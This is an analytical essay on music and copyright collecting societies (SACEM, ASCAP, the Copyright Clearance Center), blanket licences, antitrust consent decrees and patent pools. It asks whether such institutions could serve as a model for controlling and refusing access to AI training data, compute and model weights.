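# Collecting Societies as a Model for Controlling Access to AI Data, Compute and Model Weights

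## Collecting societies and the inputs of AI

A collecting society licenses rights for many owners, collects the fees and distributes them. The best-known ones work in music. A songwriter cannot visit every bar, shop and radio station that plays her songs, so she authorises a society to license them for her, and the society sends her a share of what the users pay. Other societies do the same for playwrights, visual artists and publishers of books and journals. CISAC, the societies' international confederation, dates from 1926 and had 230 member societies in 120 countries by 2015, according to CISAC's *The History of Collective Management* (2020).

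Some copyright scholars would extend the arrangement to the works on which companies train AI models. Gervais and Finlay (2026), in *Collective Management*, urge societies to widen their mandates now, while courts are still working out how copyright applies to AI. Their paper appears on the website of the Copyright Clearance Center, an American collecting society with an interest in the outcome. AI developers also need computing power, and anyone who wants to run a finished model needs its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Few works compare all three inputs with collecting societies, so a comparison between, for example, a radio licence and a register of AI chips must be made mostly without sources. The debate about training data belongs to copyright law, while the literature on computing power has developed separately and uses other precedents. For example, *Computing Power and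 the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) has an appendix on uranium.

A collecting society usually exists to grant access for a fee, and it earns nothing by turning people away. An institution meant to keep dangerous AI from people who might misuse it must be able to refuse applicants who are willing to pay. It is far from clear that an institution designed to grant access could do this.

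### From use to payment

Copyright gives the owner of a work several exclusive rights, each covering something other people may do only with permission. The reproduction right covers making copies, such as when an office worker photocopies an article. The public performance right covers playing or singing the work to the public, such as when a bar's house band plays a song. A user can need permission for one and not the other, since the bar performs the song without copying it.

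A songwriter who joins ASCAP, the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers, authorises it to license public performances of her songs, though she may still license them herself. ASCAP adds the songs to its repertoire, which is all the works it may license, and offers a bar a blanket licence, which lets it use the whole repertoire for a set period for one fee. The fee varies with the type of business, the size of the audience and the expected use of music. According to *The Future of Music Copyright Collectives in the Digital Streaming Age* (Priest, 2021), a bar with room for a hundred people that played recorded music and put on live music up to three nights a week owed ASCAP at least $770 a year at 2020 rates. Adding licences from the three other American performing rights societies could easily bring the bill above $1,500.

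The bar pays that price whether or not the band plays this particular song, but the song affects how the society divides the money. *Performing for profit* (Rosen, 2014) recounts that European societies paid out in proportion to each piece's popularity, and that ASCAP borrowed the model. This requires a count of plays. A streaming service logs every play automatically, but a bar does not, so the society must work from reports, samples or some other stand-in. ASCAP reportedly keeps ten to twelve per cent of gross revenue for its costs, which would leave between $678 and $693 of the bar's $770 for the pool from which the songwriter and her publisher draw their shares.

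If a bar plays music without a licence, ASCAP can sue on its members' behalf. Priest thinks few venue owners would buy a licence without a credible threat of a lawsuit, since many have barely heard of performance rights.

A researcher at a drug company can photocopy a chemistry journal article for her colleagues without asking permission if the journal's publisher has authorised the Copyright Clearance Center to license such copying and the company has bought an annual licence. The publisher and the company both take part by choice. The company could instead rely on fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Gervais and Finlay point out that the doctrine's uncertain reach affects what a licence is worth. Armstrong (2025), speaking as the Center's chief executive, said in *Keynote Address* that a new collective licence takes a year or more to design, much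 of it spent negotiating with publishers and users, and that she knows the balance is right when everyone feels they have given up a little too much.

Uses of a work are harder to count in photocopying than in streaming. An ordinary photocopier can record how many sheets it has printed but not which works were copied, so the sheet count doesn't show which publishers should be paid. The collecting society has to divide the fees by rules fixed in advance, using whatever evidence of copying it can gather.

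### A Paris café, a Broadway restaurant and the photocopier

French playwrights organised first, when Beaumarchais called 22 of them together in 1777 to complain about what the Paris theatres paid them. Composers followed in the next century. In CISAC's version of a story that collecting societies still tell, Ernest Bourget visited the café Les Ambassadeurs in 1847, heard his own music, and was angry that he had to pay for his dinner when the café had neither asked his permission nor paid him.

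Albinsson (2014), in *A Costly Glass of Water*, searched the Paris court archives and legal newspapers and found a rather different case. Bourget wrote lyrics, mostly comic, which other people set to music. The quarrel reported in the newspapers took place at the Café Morel, where on 7 May 1847 the staff refused to serve him a glass of sugar water because the profit on such a cheap drink would not cover the cost of an evening's music and a seat. The next day he wrote to the proprietor, forbidding the café's singers to perform his work. Albinsson could not establish whether the incident at Les Ambassadeurs ever happened. He suspects that Bourget may have gone to the Café Morel looking for a lawsuit, since one newspaper reported that most such establishments were already paying him.

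The performing right outside the theatre began, in this case at least, as a power to forbid performances, and the money came after a café had ignored the ban. Bourget asked the commercial court either to forbid the performances or to make the cafés pay him ten francs for each one. In September 1847 the court forbade Morel to use the songs. The singing continued the following summer, and in August 1848 the court awarded Bourget 300 francs from Morel and another 300 from the proprietor of Les Ambassadeurs. Morel appealed, lost in April 1849 and had to pay 500 francs more.

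Bourget and two composers, Victor Parizot and Paul Henrion, set up a collecting agency in March 1850 with a publisher's help. SACEM, the Society of Authors, Composers and Music Publishers, replaced it in February 1851 and was the first collecting society for music. Its receipts were about 14,400 francs in its first full year and reached a million in 1885. Germany's GEMA dates from 1903 by CISAC's account, and Britain's Performing Right Society from 1914.

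American composers and publishers founded ASCAP at the Hotel Claridge in New York on 13 February 1914. The society relied on the Copyright Act of 1909, under which only the copyright owner could perform a piece of music publicly for profit or license others to do so. Jazz Age Lawyer's *The Gospel of Performing Rights*, a history of the society's lawyer Nathan Burkan, describes a cautious plan to charge venue owners and not musicians. ASCAP would start with restaurants and hotels, at fees too small to be worth fighting over, and later earn most of its money from the country's ten thousand or more cinemas. Burkan wrongly expected that anyone would pay such a small fee, and seven years passed before ASCAP had any net income to distribute.

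Part of the trouble was the phrase "for profit". Restaurants argued that they owed nothing because they sold food and charged nothing at the door for the music. Victor Herbert, a composer who had helped to found ASCAP, sued Shanley's restaurant on Broadway, where professional singers performed the title song of his comic opera *Sweethearts*. He lost in both lower courts, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed them in *Herbert v. Shanley Co* (1917). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that diners pay for the whole evening, including the surroundings, and wrote, "If music did not pay it would be given up." It did not matter whether the music made the restaurant money, because profit was the purpose of having it. From then on ASCAP had a claim on any business that used music to draw customers.

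The photocopier created the same problem for print. Many companies installed the machines, and their employees copied articles without permission. Congress had invited publishers to find a way to grant permissions "easily, quickly, and at reasonable fees", in the words of a 1966 report. The Copyright Clearance Center opened in 1978, when the new Copyright Act took effect. No statute requires publishers to join, and Armstrong stresses that the Center offers only voluntary, non-exclusive licences.

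### Training data, compute and model weights

Training data is the text, images, recordings and computer code from which an AI model learns. Developers take much of it from the internet. Unlike the rights in a song, any rights in this data are split among authors, publishers, record labels and millions of people who have posted something online. The websites that host the data hold copies, as do the AI companies that have already collected it. Copying it costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place. Sastry and colleagues therefore treat data as hard to control once someone has published it. They identify intellectual property law and contracts as the main restraints, though imperfect ones across borders.

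Compute is the processing power used to train and run models, often counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. It comes from thousands of specialised chips wired together in large data centres. A developer must own such chips or rent time on them, and cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the largest owners. One manufacturer makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. Unlike a song, the same processing power cannot be used by two people at the same time.

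Model weights are the numbers, stored as files, that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run it. Strictly speaking, they are a product of AI development, made by applying compute to training data (Sastry and colleagues list algorithms as the remaining technical input), but anyone who wants to run a model needs them. The developer normally holds the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep those of their strongest models private and sell access through their own or rented servers. Other developers, including several Chinese companies, publish weights for anyone to download. Running one copy takes far less compute than training did, perhaps a few dozen chips for a large model by Sastry and colleagues' 2024 estimate, so many people who could never have trained a model can run it once its weights are published.

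### What makes a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a point users must pass through to get something they need, and where someone can observe, charge for or refuse access. Five tests make the idea more precise.

1. Users need the thing.
2. A few hands control it, or its many owners have pooled their control.
3. Someone can detect its use.
4. Someone can refuse access, or withdraw it later.
5. Substitutes are poor.

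The middle three draw partly on Sastry and colleagues, who argue that compute suits regulation because outsiders can detect it, its owners can exclude others from it, and a concentrated industry supplies it. They add that compute is easy to measure, which affects how precisely an institution can charge for it or limit its use. Need and substitutes come from the history of music licensing, where customers could sometimes turn to alternatives even when a society held all the necessary legal rights.

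A radio station in 1920 is a good test case, partly because the answers were about to change. KDKA in Pittsburgh was then the only station in the United States with a licence for regular broadcasting, according to Barnouw's *Tower in Babel*. The electrical manufacturer Westinghouse had established it, and its first broadcast, on 2 November 1920, gave that day's election results to the few people within about 300 miles who owned receivers, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Early Radio in the Federal Courts*.

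Detecting what was played was easy because there was only one station, KDKA, and anybody with a receiver could hear it, whereas Bourget had needed someone to sit in the cafés and write down titles. Control of the rights was also pooled in ASCAP, which had existed for six years but had so far struggled to collect from restaurants.

It is more doubtful that early radio stations needed ASCAP's songs. Some programmes, such as election returns, required no music. Amateurs had been playing phonograph records over the air since 1919 and people liked them, but a station with a tiny audience and no advertisements could have filled its hours with something else. Stations could also play Beethoven and Stephen Foster freely, and thousands of copyrighted songs lay outside ASCAP's repertoire, according to a National Association of Broadcasters pamphlet attacking ASCAP (NAB, 1940). NAB was not a neutral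 source, but it concedes in the same pamphlet that by 1923 stations very much wanted ASCAP's popular songs, and this deserves some weight because it went against NAB's interest. More than five hundred stations went on the air in 1922 alone, so a broadcaster without the current Broadway hits had competitors who might have them. Priest puts ASCAP's share of the music on radio in the 1920s at eighty per cent.

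A radio station in 1920 fails the refusal test outright, because nobody had established that a broadcast was a public performance for profit when the listeners paid nothing. ASCAP and the publishers took the matter up with Westinghouse early in 1922, according to Variety's *Publishers Want Royalties on "Music by Wireless" Concerts* (1922). That July, in *Does Broadcasting a Song Constitute "A Public Performance for Profit?"*, Mills (1922) argued for the copyright owners that the profit came from selling receiving sets, but admitted that they had no plan yet for charging anyone. Rosen notes that courts eventually extended the reasoning of *Herbert v. Shanley* to broadcasting, and only then could ASCAP withhold permission with any effect. Even then, ASCAP could only threaten to seek damages or an injunction, and a station willing to take the risk could still play the record. The owner of an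 AI chip has more control, since he can cut off a user by disconnecting the chip from the network.

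## Why rights holders pool their rights

Ernest Bourget at first forbade a café to perform his songs, but later collected money from cafés through an agency. Rights holders who join a collecting society similarly usually give up some say over who uses their work in exchange for a share of the fees.

### Consent or a price

Lawyers and economists describe this exchange in terms from Calabresi and Melamed's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972). Under a property rule, anyone who wants something must buy it from its owner at a price she accepts, and she can refuse every offer. Under a liability rule, anyone may take it by paying a price set by a court or another public body, even if she would have asked for more. Both rules can apply to the same thing. If Marshall wants Taney's house, he has to persuade Taney to sell, but the government can take the house and pay compensation.

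Calabresi and Melamed add a third rule, inalienability, under which the law forbids a sale even when the buyer and seller both agree to it. Inalienability is arguably closer to what a safety institution would need, because a property rule lets an owner refuse to sell but doesn't require the owner to refuse.

Copyright relies mainly on property rules, but a statutory licence is a liability rule. American law applies both to the same recordings. *The Winding Stream* (Holland, 2010) explains that an internet radio station whose listeners cannot choose the next song may play recordings under a statutory licence, at rates set by a board of three judges. A service that lets listeners pick their songs needs the copyright owners' permission.

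### Two hundred thousand contracts

Suppose 1,000 people own songs and each of 200 radio stations wants to play every owner's songs. If each station deals with each owner, they need 1,000 × 200 = 200,000 contracts. If every owner and every station instead signs one contract with a collecting society, they need only 1,000 + 200 = 1,200. If each contract takes $50 worth of people's time, the total cost falls from $10 million to $60,000. Each additional station requires 1,000 more contracts without the society, but only one with it.

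The saving depends heavily on the assumption that every station wants songs from every owner. If each station wanted songs from only ten owners, 2,000 direct contracts would be enough, and reducing that to 1,200 through a society might not save enough to cover the society's running costs. With a single owner, there would be 200 direct contracts and 201 through a society, so the society would be a waste of money. The market for advanced AI chips has few suppliers, so it is closer to the single-owner case.

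### From a right to refuse to a right to be paid

By the 1990s many scholars thought that intellectual property had become too expensive to license, and they proposed new statutory licences to fix this. Merges (1996) argued against these licences in *Contracting into liability rules*. He surveyed what he called collective rights organizations, which include collecting societies such as ASCAP and patent pools, in which several firms license their patents together. The following account of his argument draws partly on Holland's summary.

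1. Where intellectual property rights are strong, a user needs the consent of every owner whose right the use touches.
2. In some industries the same firms need one another's rights again and again, so they bear the cost of separate deals repeatedly.
3. These "repeat players" therefore have a reason to pay for a permanent organisation that makes the deals in bulk.
4. The organisation adopts rules for valuing its members' rights and offers standard terms to all comers. By contract, the members have replaced a property rule with a liability rule.
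5. Through repeated negotiation, people in the trade will come closer to the right price than a legislature or a court would.
6. Legislatures should therefore keep the rights strong, encourage such organisations, and not impose statutory licences.

The immediate question was whether Congress should create a statutory licence for the digital content that multimedia companies needed. Merges thought it should not, and saw signs that the companies were already building institutions of their own.

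The fourth step matters most for anyone interested in refusal, because it leaves the owners with a right to be paid instead of a right to say no. A songwriter who belongs to ASCAP cannot stop a bar with a blanket licence from playing her song, though no statute took that power from her. Schovsbo's *The Necessity to collectivize copyright* describes collective management in general as moving copyright from a system of property rules towards one that also uses liability rules.

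The second and third steps rest on the history of ASCAP and its American rival BMI in music, and of patent pools among makers of cars and aircraft. An organisation did form in each of these industries, so they can't show how often owners tried and failed. The argument also applies less to people who need permission only once, because nobody builds an institution to license one clip. Ard (2019), in *More Property Rules than Property?*, describes the case of Jon Else, who was making a documentary about a production of Wagner's Ring cycle. Fox wanted $10,000 for four and a half seconds of *The Simpsons* that appeared in the background of a scene, and Else cut the excerpt.

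Even among regular traders, an owner whose consent is essential can hold out for more than her right is worth to her. The last householder on a building site can do this once a developer has bought all the other plots. Ard would use liability rules against owners who refuse to bargain in good faith.

Merges also had a more technical objection to statutory licences, in response to the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Eric Talley, who had argued in 1995 that a liability rule can help people to bargain. Under such a rule, an owner who values her property highly may offer a potential user money to leave it alone, and her offer reveals what it is worth to her. But any number of people can use a song. If its owner paid one station not to play it, others could pretend that they had been about to play it too. Merges called them "phantom infringers". Since the owner cannot pay them all, she has no credible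 way to ask for more than the statutory price. In Holland's account, the parties can only negotiate downwards from that price.

### Escaping from a statutory price

Lemley (2012), in *Contracting Around Liability Rules*, calls the evidence Merges collected extremely important but incomplete. Many scholars had concluded from it that a bad property rule was easier to fix than a bad liability rule. If the law gave owners too strong a right, they could agree to a better arrangement by contract, but if a judge or legislator set the wrong price, everyone had to accept it. Lemley argues that parties can and do contract around bad liability rules too.

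He says this does not prove liability rules superior. It does mean that a legislature considering a statutory licence need not assume, as critics of such licences do, that a mistaken price will be permanent. The other objections still apply, including the cost of the hearings and the chance that the official price will be a poor starting point for bargaining.

American internet radio gives Lemley some support. In 2007 the Copyright Royalty Board published rates that, according to commentators in the radio industry, would wipe out small stations. Two years later SoundExchange, the body that collects these royalties, agreed different terms with a group of stations. Holland calculates that the agreed rates for 2010 were 51 per cent of the board's. So the parties did replace the official rates with their own, but only after Congress had passed Acts in 2008 and 2009 that allowed it. The agreed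 rates were also lower than the official ones, as the ceiling argument would predict.

Other deals have gone the opposite way. García's *Super-Statutory Contracting* (2020) examines copyright owners who started with a liability rule and negotiated stronger protection than the statute gave them. In one of her examples, YouTube's Content ID agreement lets owners block infringing uploads in advance, while the statute provided only for removing them afterwards. In another, a 2012 deal, the radio company Clear Channel agreed to pay the record label Big Machine for ordinary radio broadcasts, for which American law gave the label no right to charge. In return, according to a review on Jotwell, Clear Channel got a predictable share-of-revenue rate for online plays in place of the statutory fee for each play. These deals are evidence that a statutory price can be bargained up as well as down, but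 they were made between large companies, with few parties involved and other things to trade.

Dotan Oliar, who reviewed García's article for Jotwell, concludes that the choice of rule has less effect than scholars had supposed on whether the parties reach a deal. It still affects how they divide the gains, and so how much they are willing to invest beforehand.

Merges and Lemley were arguing about how to get licences agreed. For an owner who wants to refuse a licence, the two rules differ much more than Lemley's reply might suggest. A property rule lets her refuse, but under a liability rule she has to persuade every possible user to give up something the law allows, and phantom infringers could make that ruinously expensive. Content ID shows that a private agreement can restore some power to block, but in that case one company controlled the site where everybody uploaded.

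### The cost of a second society

Besides the cost of contracts, rights holders face the cost of finding bars that play music without a licence and, if necessary, suing them. An ordinary songwriter's share of a small bar's yearly fee would not cover an investigator's evening there, let alone a lawyer. A collecting society's investigator can listen for every member's songs at the same cost as for one member's.

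Record-keeping also costs less per member as a society grows. Towse (2012), in *Economics of Copyright Collecting Societies and Digital Rights*, describes three databases that a society must maintain: one of works and their owners, one of the details needed to pay those owners, and one of licensees. Most of the cost comes at the start. If the system costs $10 million, for example, that is $1,000 per member for a society with 10,000 members and $100 per member for one with 100,000. New members also benefit existing ones by giving the society a larger repertoire to sell.

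Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one supplier can serve all of it more cheaply than two or more could. Towse compares collective licensing to gas pipes and railway track. A rival could build a second set of databases, but it would have to pay to collect the same information again.

The United States has four performing rights societies, so a monopoly is not inevitable. The societies can compete for songwriters, but having four probably doesn't help a bar much. Each society licenses different songs, so a bar that plays a wide range of music may need all four licences rather than just the cheapest.

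### Copper, zinc and patents

Separate owners may also charge more than a single seller would, even if contracts cost nothing to write. The French economist Augustin Cournot worked this out in 1838 using copper and zinc, which together make brass. The metals are complements, meaning each is worth more to a buyer who has the other. Gilbert's *Collective Rights Organizations* (2017) applies the point to patents, where lawyers call it royalty stacking.

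Suppose that anyone who makes a certain video player needs two patents. The number of players sold, in thousands, is 120 minus the total royalty per player in dollars, and licensing the patents costs their owners nothing. A single owner of both would earn the most by charging $60 per player. Manufacturers would sell 60,000 players, and the owner would earn $3.6 million.

If the patents were split between two owners who set their royalties separately, each would charge $40. When one charges $40, the other earns *p*(80 − *p*) thousand dollars from a royalty of *p*, which is greatest when *p* is also $40. The total royalty is therefore $80, sales fall to 40,000, and the owners earn $3.2 million between them, so buyers pay more and the owners earn less than under a single owner. This happens because an owner who raises her royalty by a dollar keeps the whole dollar on each player that still sells,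 while the other owner bears part of the loss on those that don't. With *n* owners the total royalty is 120*n*/(*n* + 1) dollars. Ten owners would charge about $109 in all, sales would fall to about 11,000 players, and the owners would share $1.19 million.

A patent owner can ask for so much because a court may issue an injunction ordering the manufacturer to stop selling. Lemley and Shapiro, in *Patent Holdup and Royalty Stacking*, point out that patent owners license or settle far more patents than they litigate to judgment, so litigation rules have their main economic effect on the terms people negotiate. Ard gives the example of Research in Motion, the maker of the BlackBerry, which paid $612.5 million to settle with one patent owner and avoid an injunction.

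A patent pool puts the owners in roughly the position of a single seller. Gilbert describes a pool proposed in 1997 for MPEG-2, a video compression standard used in DVD players and set-top boxes. Nine owners held 27 patents that they considered essential to the standard. An administrator, MPEG LA, would sell a single licence covering all 27 and divide the royalties according to each owner's share of the patents. The owners could still license their patents separately, and an independent expert would check that each patent was essential.

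The expert's job was to limit the pool to complementary patents. When two patents are substitutes, so that a manufacturer needs only one of them, competition between their owners keeps royalties down. A joint price would end that competition, which is why antitrust law limits what pools may do.

Cournot's reasoning supports ASCAP less strongly than it supports a pool of essential patents, because a bar can usually replace one song with another, which makes songs at least partly substitutes. The case for pooling music rights therefore has to rest mainly on the savings on contracts and enforcement.

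### Whether technology makes societies unnecessary

If collecting societies exist because making contracts and monitoring users is expensive, cheaper computing might remove the need for them. The legal scholar Ariel Katz described this scenario in work from 2006 and 2010, which Towse summarises. Owners would license their works individually using digital rights management, software that controls what people can do with a file. A competitive market in managing rights could then emerge by itself and make the societies redundant, or at least expose them to rivals.

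The European Commission wanted Europe's national collecting societies to compete across borders for online music. In *Regulating Copyright Collecting Societies*, Towse and Handke (2007) predicted that even if the Commission succeeded, economies of scale would soon leave the European Union with one society or a handful.

Towse wrote in 2012 that hopes for digital rights management had faded. Record labels had abandoned some types of the software because of legal problems and customers' dislike of it. Companies were also licensing music and books that they had once sold outright, so there were more licences to arrange. She cited an estimate by the consultancy KEA that an online service offering more than a million titles in several European countries could need up to two years and €260,000 to obtain its licences, though she advised caution with such figures.

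The €260,000 covers finding the owners and agreeing terms but excludes enforcement, so even a perfect count of every play would not reduce it. Streaming services have shown that computers can make some uses much easier to track, as in Katz's scenario, but a large part of the expense did not come from tracking. Some of it came from bargaining power, since the major labels and publishers controlled three-quarters of the market and took longer to negotiate with. Collecting societies reduced some costs but added others, because a service had to deal with them country by country.

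More recent evidence is limited but also favours the sceptics. Wolters Kluwer's *Essential Economics of Collective Copyright Management in the Twenty-First Century*, which summarises a chapter in a new edition of a standard handbook, finds little indication that technology has made the societies obsolete. Each transaction has probably become cheaper, but there are more of them. According to the summary, systematic empirical research is scarce.

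Economists who accept that a society is a natural monopoly still disagree about how much to regulate it. Towse and Handke place Merges at one end of this debate because he trusts industries to find their own solutions. They cite Stanley Besen, Sheila Kirby and Steven Salop (1992) for the view that a monopolistic society may need regulation to limit its power over new members as well as over users.

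A society that divides its income equally can have a commercial motive to exclude new members. Suppose 100 members share $1 million, or $10,000 each. A newcomer's songs would bring in another $6,000 and cost $500 to administer. Admitting her would increase the society's net income by $5,500, but each share would fall to about $9,955, so the existing members would do better to keep her out. A society that paid strictly by use would have less reason to exclude her. In any case, most societies must admit every creator with a minimum repertoire, by custom and in many countries by law. Even where a society does turn songwriters away, users who have paid can still use the songs it licenses.

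### Many owners, each able to refuse

All these savings come from bringing many owners together, and the owners must be able to withhold what they own. Watt's *Collective Management as a Business Strategy for Creators*, an introduction written for the World Intellectual Property Organization, defines ownership primarily as the right to exclude others, along with the right to include them at a price. Without it, he writes, meaningful transactions would be largely impossible. ASCAP faced this problem with New York's restaurants before *Herbert v. Shanley*.

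The American car industry had a similar experience. *The Anti Commons Revisited* (Barnett, 2016) dates its first patent pool to 1903–1911, the same years as the litigation between the holders of George Selden's automobile patent and Ford. The pool depended on that patent and ended after an appeals court held in 1911 that Ford's cars did not infringe it. The industry's second pool lasted from 1915 to 1957.

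Of the three inputs to AI, training data is the most like music because it has so many owners, but it is uncertain how far copyright allows them to refuse its use. By contrast, a developer that keeps its model weights private can already refuse anyone access, and it has no co-owners to pool that power with. Saving on contracts would give it little reason to join a common body, so it would need another reason, such as a law or an agreement with its competitors.

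## The blanket licence and the duty to license

A songwriter who joins ASCAP largely gives up the power to choose who performs her songs. ASCAP has little choice either, because a court order requires it to license almost anyone who asks. The order came out of an antitrust case and was not concerned with keeping music from people who might misuse it.

### One fee for everything

The holder of a blanket licence doesn't need permission for individual songs and pays nothing extra for playing more of them. The *Second Amended Final Judgment* (2001), the order of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York that governs ASCAP, includes the second feature in its definition of the licence. If a bar pays $770 a year and plays ASCAP songs 30,000 times, each play costs about 2.6 cents. If it plays them 60,000 times, it still pays $770, so each play costs about 1.3 cents.

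The blanket licence also gives users speed and legal safety. A lawyer wrote in 1954 that "the disk-jockey's itchy fingers and the bandleader's restive baton" cannot wait for contracts with individual publishers. The licence covers every song in the repertoire, so a band that takes a request does not expose the bar to a lawsuit from an ASCAP member.

Under a blanket licence, a songwriter loses control over her own price. A radio station with the licence pays nothing extra to play any song it covers, so an unknown writer cannot win airtime by charging less than a famous one. She can still license her songs directly, but she cannot choose who uses them, because a user she turns down can get a licence from ASCAP.

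### Six days in 1941

In 1941 the blanket licence was the only one ASCAP offered. The American government had brought a criminal antitrust complaint against it in 1934, but obtained an adjournment partway through the trial and never resumed it. The government filed a new complaint on 26 February 1941, while broadcasters were boycotting ASCAP's music. According to a later petition by the Department of Justice, this complaint alleged that ASCAP's members had agreed to stop competing with one another and to give ASCAP the exclusive right to license their works. Under such an agreement, a station that disliked ASCAP's price could not have licensed the same songs from anyone else.

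The case was over by 4 March. ASCAP accepted a consent decree, a court order whose terms both sides agree to without a trial, so no court ever found that it had broken the law. BMI, which broadcasters had set up in 1939 as a rival, accepted a decree of its own the same year. The court amended ASCAP's decree extensively in 1950 and adopted the present version in June 2001. Its main terms on access are these:

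- ASCAP may acquire only non-exclusive rights, and may not interfere when members license their works directly.
- ASCAP must license its whole repertoire to any music user who asks in writing.
- ASCAP may not discriminate between "similarly situated" users, meaning those in the same industry that run similar businesses and use music in similar ways.
- If the two sides cannot agree on a fee within 60 days, the user may ask a federal court to set a reasonable one, and may play the music in the meantime.

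The decree defines a music user as anyone who runs a place or business where copyrighted music is performed, or who puts on such performances directly. It contains no test of the user's character or purposes. ASCAP must also admit any songwriter who has had at least one work regularly published, so it can turn away few music users or songwriters.

ASCAP may license specified works only if the user and the members concerned have both asked it to in writing, or if a member has not answered ASCAP's notice of the user's request within thirty days. A songwriter can therefore block a licence for her song alone, but not a blanket licence that includes it.

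In 2016 the government asked the court to hold ASCAP in contempt over about 150 agreements that gave it exclusive rights, alleging that they breached the decree's rule against such rights. Some of the agreements had expired by the time of the *Proposed Settlement Agreement and Order* that followed.

### CBS asks to pay by the song

A consent decree does not protect a company from private lawsuits, so a court could still find the blanket licence illegal. CBS, a television network with about 200 affiliated stations, had held blanket licences from ASCAP and BMI since the late 1940s. In December 1969 its president wrote to both societies asking for a new kind of licence, with payments based on how much music the network used. Each society replied that it would treat the letter as an application under its decree, but neither decree provided for that kind of licence. CBS sued, arguing that thousands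 of songwriters who should have been competing were fixing a price together.

American courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing between competitors, *per se*, which means without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which requires examining the agreement's effect on competition. An appeals court held that the blanket licence was illegal *per se*. The US Supreme Court reversed that decision in *BMI v. CBS* (1979), and all nine justices agreed that the *per se* rule did not apply.

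Justice Byron White wrote that the blanket licence was price-fixing only in the literal sense that two business partners fix prices when they set a price for their services. ASCAP sold licences, monitored users and enforced copyright, which few songwriters could have afforded to do alone. White also thought that the licence was to some extent a different product from the songs in it, since no individual could sell immediate access to millions of works.

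The non-exclusive rights required by the 1941 settlement helped to save the blanket licence, because White's last argument relied on them. ASCAP's members could deal with CBS directly, and the trial court had found no practical obstacle to this, although the network would have needed between 4,000 and 8,000 transactions a year. White concluded that CBS "had a real choice". Justice John Paul Stevens, who dissented on other grounds, thought that refusing to sell anything but blanket licences would clearly have been illegal if the two societies had been the only source of permission.

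Stevens would have held the societies' policy unlawful under the rule of reason because they refused to license less than their whole repertoire. When NBC asked in 1971 for a licence covering the 2,217 ASCAP songs it used most on its variety shows, ASCAP refused. The fee was a percentage of advertising revenue, so it reflected what a network could afford rather than what music it played. ASCAP already divided its income among members according to use, and Stevens found it difficult to see why it could not charge users in the same way. He also thought CBS's alternative was poor, because the network would have had to keep paying millions of dollars for its blanket licence for up to a year while it arranged to do without it.

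This argument seems good for a television network, which knows in advance what it will broadcast and keeps records of it. It is much weaker for a bar. White himself noted that networks had a less obvious need for a blanket licence than smaller users did. The Supreme Court left the rule-of-reason question to the appeals court, which upheld the licence in 1980.

### The decrees after eighty years

The decrees have no expiry date, and only the court can end them. Priest considers ASCAP's and BMI's blanket licences comparable to compulsory ones, because the decrees leave the two societies so little discretion over whom they license and at what price.

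In 2019, while the Justice Department was reviewing both decrees, ASCAP proposed replacing them with a single, more limited one that would lapse after a transitional period. The department closed its review in January 2021. In *Statement of the Department of Justice*, Delrahim (2021), the head of its antitrust division, argued that a compulsory licence hands the decision about use to a third party whose goals may differ from the owner's. He nevertheless left the decrees unchanged and recommended a review every five years. According to Next TV's *DOJ: More Study Needed of ASCAP, BMI Consent Decrees* (2021), the department had ended more than 580 old decrees, but Delrahim said that the music industry relied heavily on these two.

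*Antitrust Regulation of Copyright Markets* (Noti-Victor and Tang, 2024) suggests similar decrees for other concentrated copyright industries, as an alternative to blocking mergers. A company under such a decree might have to grant a licence to anyone who asks, and a court could set the price if negotiations failed.

The decrees still bind only ASCAP and BMI, as the US Copyright Office (2025) noted in a November letter to Congress. Together they have about 90 per cent of the market. SESAC, founded in 1931, is outside the decrees, and so are three newer societies that the US Copyright Office's *Issues Related to Performing Rights Organizations* (2025) lists: Global Music Rights (2013), PRO Music Rights (2018) and AllTrack (2019). Ordinary antitrust law applies to these four, but no decree obliges them to license everyone.

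That freedom to refuse a licence mostly helps a society to charge more for one, and the society can use it even when it controls only part of a song. Many songs have several writers, who may belong to different societies, and a station needs permission for every share. If one of three co-writers belongs to Global Music Rights, a station with licences only from ASCAP and BMI cannot safely play the song. A committee representing television stations told the Copyright Office that when a fourth society recruited writers from the existing ones, stations had to buy four licences for the coverage they had got from three. ASCAP said in the same inquiry that users have to pay the unregulated societies what their repertoires are worth, because no decree guarantees access.

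### A German duty to license

German law reaches a similar result by statute. Section 34 of the Collecting Societies Act of 2016 requires every society to license the rights it manages to anyone who asks, on reasonable terms, as an Act of 1965 did before it. The duty covers all societies, not just those the government has sued, so a new society could not escape it as Global Music Rights escaped the American decrees.

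During a fee dispute, an ASCAP user can play the music without paying until the court sets an interim fee, which it must do within 90 days of a request from either side. A German user must pay the part of the fee she accepts and either deposit the rest or pay it under reserve. The law then treats the licence as granted, so prolonging the dispute neither keeps her out nor gets her free music.

Germany's duty to license has a narrow exception. In *Seeing is Believing* (2009), the Federal Court of Justice held that a society may refuse a licence if it is not abusing its monopoly and has legitimate interests that outweigh the user's. A society must therefore justify each refusal.

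### Unpaid bills, political rallies and limited licences

Charging a fee differs from refusing a licence, because a refusal keeps a user out whatever she offers. But a collecting society free to set any price could in effect refuse a bar by asking for a million dollars. A duty to license therefore does little to protect users unless someone other than the society can decide what price is reasonable.

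ASCAP need not license anyone who is in material breach of a licence agreement by failing to pay a fee that is "indisputably owed". If a nightclub admits that it owes $2,000 and doesn't pay, ASCAP can refuse it a new licence, but it cannot refuse because of a debt that the club genuinely disputes. Once the club pays, ASCAP has to license it again. This exception is a way of collecting fees, and it would not affect a wealthy user with bad intentions.

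A songwriter who objects to hearing her song at a political rally would probably turn down even a larger fee. The ASCAP decree gives her limited help. If a member tells it to, ASCAP may withhold a song from its licensees where this is a reasonable way to prevent "indiscriminate performances" or to preserve the value of the rights in the song. It may not withhold a song to get more money for performing it. It is doubtful whether the permission covers political objections, because a campaign that plays one carefully chosen song at every rally is hardly performing it indiscriminately.

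BMI deals with the problem by selling political campaigns a separate licence, from which it can remove works if a songwriter or publisher objects. In June 2020 it told Donald Trump's campaign that it had removed the Rolling Stones' songs. The campaign could not get them back by paying BMI more, so this was a true refusal to a particular user within a system built to grant access. The refusal was small, since the campaign could still play almost everything else in BMI's repertoire.

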